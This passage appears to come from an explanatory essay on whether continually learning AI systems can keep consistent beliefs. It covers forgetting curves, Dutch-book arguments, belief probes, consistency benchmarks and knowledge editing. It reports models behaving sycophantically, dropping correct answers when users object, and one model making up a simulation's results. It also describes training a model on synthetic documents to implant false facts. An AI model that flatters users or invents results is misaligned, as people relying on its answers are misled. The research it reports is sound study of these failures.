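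The resemblance to people is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Kang and colleagues fitted each model's forgetting curve with a standard theory of human memory and measured how far the fitted values were from typical human ones:

distance = (*θ* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*θ* − *μ*)

Here *θ* holds the model's three values (how fast memories fade, how noisy recall is, and how strong a memory must be for recall), *μ* holds the human averages, and Σ describes how these values vary across people. A person drawn at random from this distribution would score about 3 on average. Mamba, the most human-like model, scored 273. Llama 3 scored 500, further from people than any of the small networks that changed their weights.

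The spacing effect may also have a different cause in the model than in people. In people it appears over days or weeks, with sleep in between, while the model's practice and test all fit in one prompt. Spaced practice repeatedly takes the model away from the target chain and back again, as the final test does. The prompts also labelled each block as the target task or as interference, and these labels helped most when practice was spaced. People don't get such labels in everyday life. Without them, a model might well mix up the chains, since Li and colleagues calculate that later tasks cause more forgetting in a context when they are statistically similar to the earlier one.

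### Could context protect the weights?

Context and weight updates might work together, rather than as separate stages as in the simple picture of day and night. In a 2026 machine-learning conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented tests of the idea that a model that learns well from its context will forget less when its weights change. The proposed reason is that such a model can identify its current task more accurately, so training can target the weights for that task.

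Training on one input changes the output for another in proportion to how much their representations overlap, so a model that represents its tasks separately should forget less. Suppose Brandt writes the day first and another supplier writes the month first. If the model represents the date 03/04 as (1, 0) for both suppliers, the overlap is 1, and training on Brandt's invoices changes how the model reads the other supplier's dates just as much as Brandt's. If the model uses the rest of the invoice to identify the supplier, it might represent the date as (1, 0) for Brandt and (0, 1) for the other supplier. The overlap is then zero, and the update to this layer doesn't change its output for the other supplier's date.

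The abstract of Chan's talk gives no figures, so it is hard to say how large the effect is or whether it would last through months of updates. The idea fits the experiment in which rats learned new flavours quickly in a familiar arena, because they could connect the new information to what they already knew. It also suggests that a long context might make changes to the weights safer, even if it can't replace them.

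## Must a general intelligence keep its beliefs consistent, and do current models?

A system that keeps learning has to reconcile each new fact with what it already believes. Suppose Brandt, the supplier that changed its date format, moves its office from Leeds to York. An assistant that learns of the move should stop giving out the Leeds address and also change its answer about which county Brandt is in. None of the main definitions of AGI lists consistency as a separate requirement, but a system without it would be hard to trust in most jobs.

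Consistency can mean having no contradictory beliefs at any one time, so that the assistant doesn't believe both that Brandt is in Leeds and that it is in York. It can also mean giving the same answer however a question is worded, whether a user asks "Has Brandt moved?" or "Is Brandt still in Leeds?" A third meaning is revising related beliefs when one changes. A system can be consistent in some of these senses but not others. A model that kept placing Brandt in Leeds after it had moved, however the question was worded, would never contradict itself, but it would have failed to revise its beliefs.

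### A bet that loses either way

The best-known argument for consistency comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who wrote about probability in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose a manager is 60% sure that Brandt will deliver on Friday and also 60% sure that it won't. She should then consider £0.60 a fair price for each of two bets, one that pays £1 if Brandt delivers and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both for £1.20, she loses £0.20 whatever happens, because exactly one of them pays.

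A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. De Finetti proved that a person's probabilities are safe from every Dutch book if and only if some single probability distribution fits them all. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the size of the guaranteed loss to measure how inconsistent a model's probabilities are.

Although nobody has to accept such bets, a company can lose money in much the same way if its assistant tells the purchasing department that Friday's delivery will probably fail and the warehouse that it will probably arrive. The company may then pay for both emergency stock and extra staff to unload the lorry, and one of those payments is wasted.

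Consistent beliefs can still be false. Andrews and Sarkar point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) that a forecaster certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

### Inconsistent people

If general intelligence required fully consistent beliefs, people wouldn't have it. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox. Suppose a historian has checked each of the 300 statements in her book and believes them all, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet each of them is reasonable. If each statement has a 99% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she would be less reasonable if she left out the warning.

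But her probabilities are consistent. She can be 99% sure of each statement and 95% sure that at least one is wrong, and nobody could make a Dutch book against her. The paradox is a good reason to allow some contradictions among the things someone believes outright, but it doesn't justify being 60% sure both ways, as the manager was.

In 1982 David Lewis, another philosopher, admitted to a plainer mistake. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments that he used on different occasions and had never brought together. Once he did, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

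No finite mind can check everything it believes for contradictions. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak showed how quickly checking with a truth table becomes impossible as the number of beliefs grows. A table for 100 independent claims has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and a computer checking a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods can skip most of the rows, but nobody applies them to everything they believe.

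Gilbert Harman argued in the same year that even when people find a contradiction, logic doesn't tell them which belief to give up. Someone with no time to sort it out may do best to keep both beliefs for now and avoid relying on them together. Harman also thought it foolish to work out every consequence of one's beliefs, since most of those consequences are trivial.

By Cherniak's own standard, a rational agent must remove some of its inconsistencies but need not remove them all. A reasonable version for AGI is that a system should repair a contradiction when it notices one that matters to its work, as Lewis did. Most adults can do this, though they sometimes defend a mistake instead. The repair also has to last. H.M. would have forgotten it by the next day, and a frozen model loses it when the conversation ends, unless the harness saves it.

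### What counts as a belief in a model?

A model can give contradictory answers without having contradictory beliefs, for instance if it tells each user what that user wants to hear. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for beliefs inside the network. They propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

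- **Accuracy:** it should mostly be right about things the model ought to know from its training.
- **Coherence:** it should obey logic and probability, and treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity:** it should work the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it when producing an answer. If researchers change the internal signal for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella.

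One standard alone can be misleading. Researchers had trained a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones, and it was more than 80% accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not" in them, its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so it had probably learned to detect something that was only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

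Sceptics object that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and they came to form accurate beliefs because doing so helped them reproduce. This is a good reply, but it shows only that models could have beliefs.

It may also be hard to find a single thing inside a model that acts as a belief. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared four measures of confidence as users questioned a small model's answers. The model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy was rising. The probability it gave to the words of its answer often rose. A probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The model's judgment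 of whether its own answer was true barely changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer. If all four measures reflected a single belief, they should have moved together. However, the probe result did not hold up in four of the other models, and larger models may be more unified. Most consistency tests avoid this problem by measuring only models' answers.

### Rewording and separate conversations

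Language models still sometimes change their answers when a question is reworded. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained one model to reword factual questions, without changing their meaning, so that other models would answer wrongly. Stronger models made fewer mistakes on any one rewording, but they still failed on the worst of several.

Another test is to ask whether an action was wrong, and then separately whether it was acceptable. A consistent model should say yes to exactly one of these. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore calculated

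bias = *P*(yes to "wrong") + *P*(yes to "acceptable") − 1

If a model says yes to the first question 40% of the time and to the second 50% of the time, its bias is −10 percentage points. Without pressure from the user, the models' biases on moral questions were at most 6.6 points in either direction. When the user disagreed with the model's earlier answer, the bias usually moved towards "no", by as much as 26.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model then often denied both that an action was wrong and that it was acceptable.

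Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, for probabilities about the next day's share prices, with each question in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a price change would fall in one range and 38.33% for the range next to it, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% for the two ranges together. Someone could buy bets on the two separate ranges for 0.7833, sell a bet on the combined range for 0.8167, and keep the difference of 0.0334, because the payouts always cancel. Since this takes three bets of one unit each, the profit is about 0.011 per unit staked.

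All 15 models were inconsistent to some extent. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more consistent probabilities also tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant remarks, such as a user mentioning that they had coffee that morning, made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent, and some increased its inconsistency about tenfold. Chance explains little of this, because 95% of its answers were identical across five repeats. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share into one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared.

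Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern with questions about politics, technology and films. Under the rules of probability, for example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule in more than half the cases. When they asked them in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in only 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of 30.

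Filbry and colleagues conclude that these models can apply the rules but have no lasting shared record to keep their answers consistent across conversations. Every conversation uses the same weights, but the weights evidently don't hold a settled probability for each event, so the model works one out each time. The separate conversations are a little like Lewis's fragments, which caused no trouble until he brought them together. Within one conversation, the better models come fairly close to the human standard of avoiding or repairing contradictions they can see.

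Models can also revise their beliefs well if they can reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify invented proteins and gave them the exact probability of each experimental result. When the models had to answer immediately, their probabilities soon drifted far from those required by Bayes' rule, and they ended up much less sure of the right protein than an ideal reasoner would have been. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 matched the ideal reasoner. A harder version of the test needed a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but made up the simulation's results. When the researchers gave it a tool for running code, it wrote a working simulation.

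### When a user disagrees

When a model changes its answer after a user objects, it may be making a sensible correction or being sycophantic, which means telling people what they want to hear. In a 2023 experiment described in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), simply asking "are you sure?" made ten models change an average of 46% of their answers. This figure doesn't separate good changes from bad ones.

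Huang and Zhang tested 11 more recent models by replaying the same conversation with and without the user's objection. The result depended heavily on what the user said. GPT-5 mini changed its moral verdicts 38.1 percentage points more often than without the objection when the user stated the opposite view with fair confidence, but only 4.7 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdicts more in response to mild doubt (21.7 points) than to the opposite view (13.1 points). Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts in either case.

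Models changed their answers far more often on questions where their answers already varied from one attempt to the next. These changes are less troubling, since a model that gives each answer about half the time had no consistent answer to begin with. But for the most easily swayed models, about half of the total effect came from questions they had previously answered the same way every time.

Arithmetic questions make it possible to tell whether a model that changes its answer is correcting a mistake or just giving in to the user. After an objection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation, and when it did, it reached the right answer at least 84% of the time. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new work, and when the user stated the opposite view, it was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Sonnet's behaviour meets the standard of repairing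 a mistake once someone points it out, and Haiku's does not, but a test that counted every change as a failure would score both poorly.

The newest models still have this problem. *FIGS* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and most of the six other models it tested were often sycophantic with an ordinary system prompt. A prompt instructing them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but made most of them more likely to be cold towards users who deserved support.

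Tran tested the effect of a user's objection separately from that of any answer the user suggested. In small models, an objection alone almost never corrected an error. The models changed their answers when the user supplied one, whether or not it was right. Tran found 81 cases in which a model with 7 billion weights was still wrong after being asked again. Further requests to reconsider corrected two of them, while stating the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. Text from a search could also turn correct answers into wrong ones. In the worst case, a retrieved sentence that did not contain the right answer did this to 70% of the answers a model had previously got right.

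### Brandt moves to York

New information can also be true, and then the model should accept it and work out what follows. Cohen, Biran and colleagues called these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test whether models work them out. They gave older models one new fact at a time, either by editing the weights or by starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the fact.

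The table applies four of their question types to Brandt's move. Nobody has run this test on Brandt, so the percentages are average scores for each question type. ROME is an editing method that makes a small change to the weights to replace one fact.

| Question | Before the move | After the move | GPT-2, edited with ROME | GPT-3, fact in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which county is Brandt in? | West Yorkshire | North Yorkshire | 27% | 44% |
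| Which river runs through its home city? | Aire | Ouse | 38% | 90% |
| Where is the firm that its finance director works for? | Leeds | York | 38% | 82% |
| Who founded Brandt? | No change | No change | 38% | 86% |

GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so comparing the two columns overstates the prompt's advantage. When both methods were tested on the same LLaMA model, the prompt still beat ROME by 29 points on average. The bottom row is perhaps the most worrying, because it shows that editing one fact about a subject usually damaged others that should have stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

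The county question was hard even with the fact in the prompt. It requires the model to apply the general rule that a firm in a city is also in that city's county. GPT-3 lost many of these points by declining to answer. *ChainEdit* (2025) still calls this type of question the most challenging. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models also do worse as questions require more logical steps.

A current reasoning model would probably get all four right if the news about Brandt were in its context, because it could write down that York is in North Yorkshire before answering. It should also recognize that Brandt was still in Leeds in 2024 and that last year's invoices are not mistakes. In a new conversation without the news, it would again base all its answers on Leeds.

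The results of fine-tuning depend on the training material. If the model were trained only on the sentence "Brandt has moved to York", it might repeat the sentence but give the wrong river, as O'Neill and colleagues found with their invented facts. It might also fail to mention Brandt when asked which suppliers are in York, because of the reversal curse.

Much more varied training can get a model to use a new fact in its reasoning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false facts to Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents that took it for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages. One fact was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The model generally used this temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven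 or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and it applied most of the other facts in the same way. A model trained this way on Brandt's move would probably give the right county and river, and might even change its estimate of delivery costs.

Putting a false fact in the prompt worked about as well as training on these tasks. But when a second model argued against the fact for four turns, the prompted model often abandoned it, while the trained one usually didn't. So an assistant given Brandt's move only in its context might go back to answering "Leeds" if a user insisted, whereas one trained on the move probably wouldn't.

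Holding on to a belief is good only if the belief is true, but the trained model often defended a false cake temperature against correct arguments. Longer reasoning did not consistently help another model. If the standard is repairing a contradiction once it is noticed, a model can fail because training has made it too firm or because prompting has made it too easily swayed.

The trained model could also be inconsistent in the way Lewis was. Slocum and colleagues taught it that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when the true law uses the square. It used the cube to solve physics problems, but when asked to find errors in a text that made the same claim, it correctly said the claim was false. False claims like this one, which contradicted basic knowledge, were the hardest to implant. A probe designed to detect false claims could not distinguish some of the more plausible ones from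 real knowledge.

### Why learning makes consistency harder

A frozen model's weights may contain contradictions, but using the model doesn't add new ones. In a system that keeps learning, any new fact can contradict an earlier one. A system with 1,000 saved notes has 499,500 pairs that could conflict. Checking every pair would still miss an inconsistency like Lewis's, which appears only when three beliefs are put together, and there are about 166 million sets of three.

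The system's different kinds of memory can also conflict. After Brandt's move, the weights may store Leeds, a saved note may list York, and a contract in the context may give the old address. An old contract or a mistaken user can mislead a system that always trusts its context, but a system that always trusts its weights can't learn anything new. The system has to work out, often while a customer is waiting, which source is most recent and reliable.

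Updating the weights also risks catastrophic forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues tried to reduce it by making successive updates overlap less, but the model's accuracy on earlier facts barely changed, at 46.7% compared with 44.4%.

An AI system may also hold thousands of conversations at once, while a person has one stream of experience. If the system keeps separate notes for each conversation, two copies of the assistant can believe different things about Brandt. Shared notes can spread one user's mistake to everyone. Herrmann and Levinstein decided not to require that a model's beliefs stay stable when its weights change, partly because most people use frozen models. They expected this question to become more important for models that have lasting memory or keep learning.

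Filbry and colleagues suggest keeping an explicit record of a system's beliefs that carries over between conversations and that people can inspect. The record could also include the source and date of each belief. If the assistant had noted that it learned of the move from a letter of 3 April, and the letter turned out to be a forgery, it could find and recheck everything it had concluded from the letter. People, by contrast, often go on believing something after forgetting why they first believed it, as Harman pointed out, and so may not notice when the original evidence is discredited.
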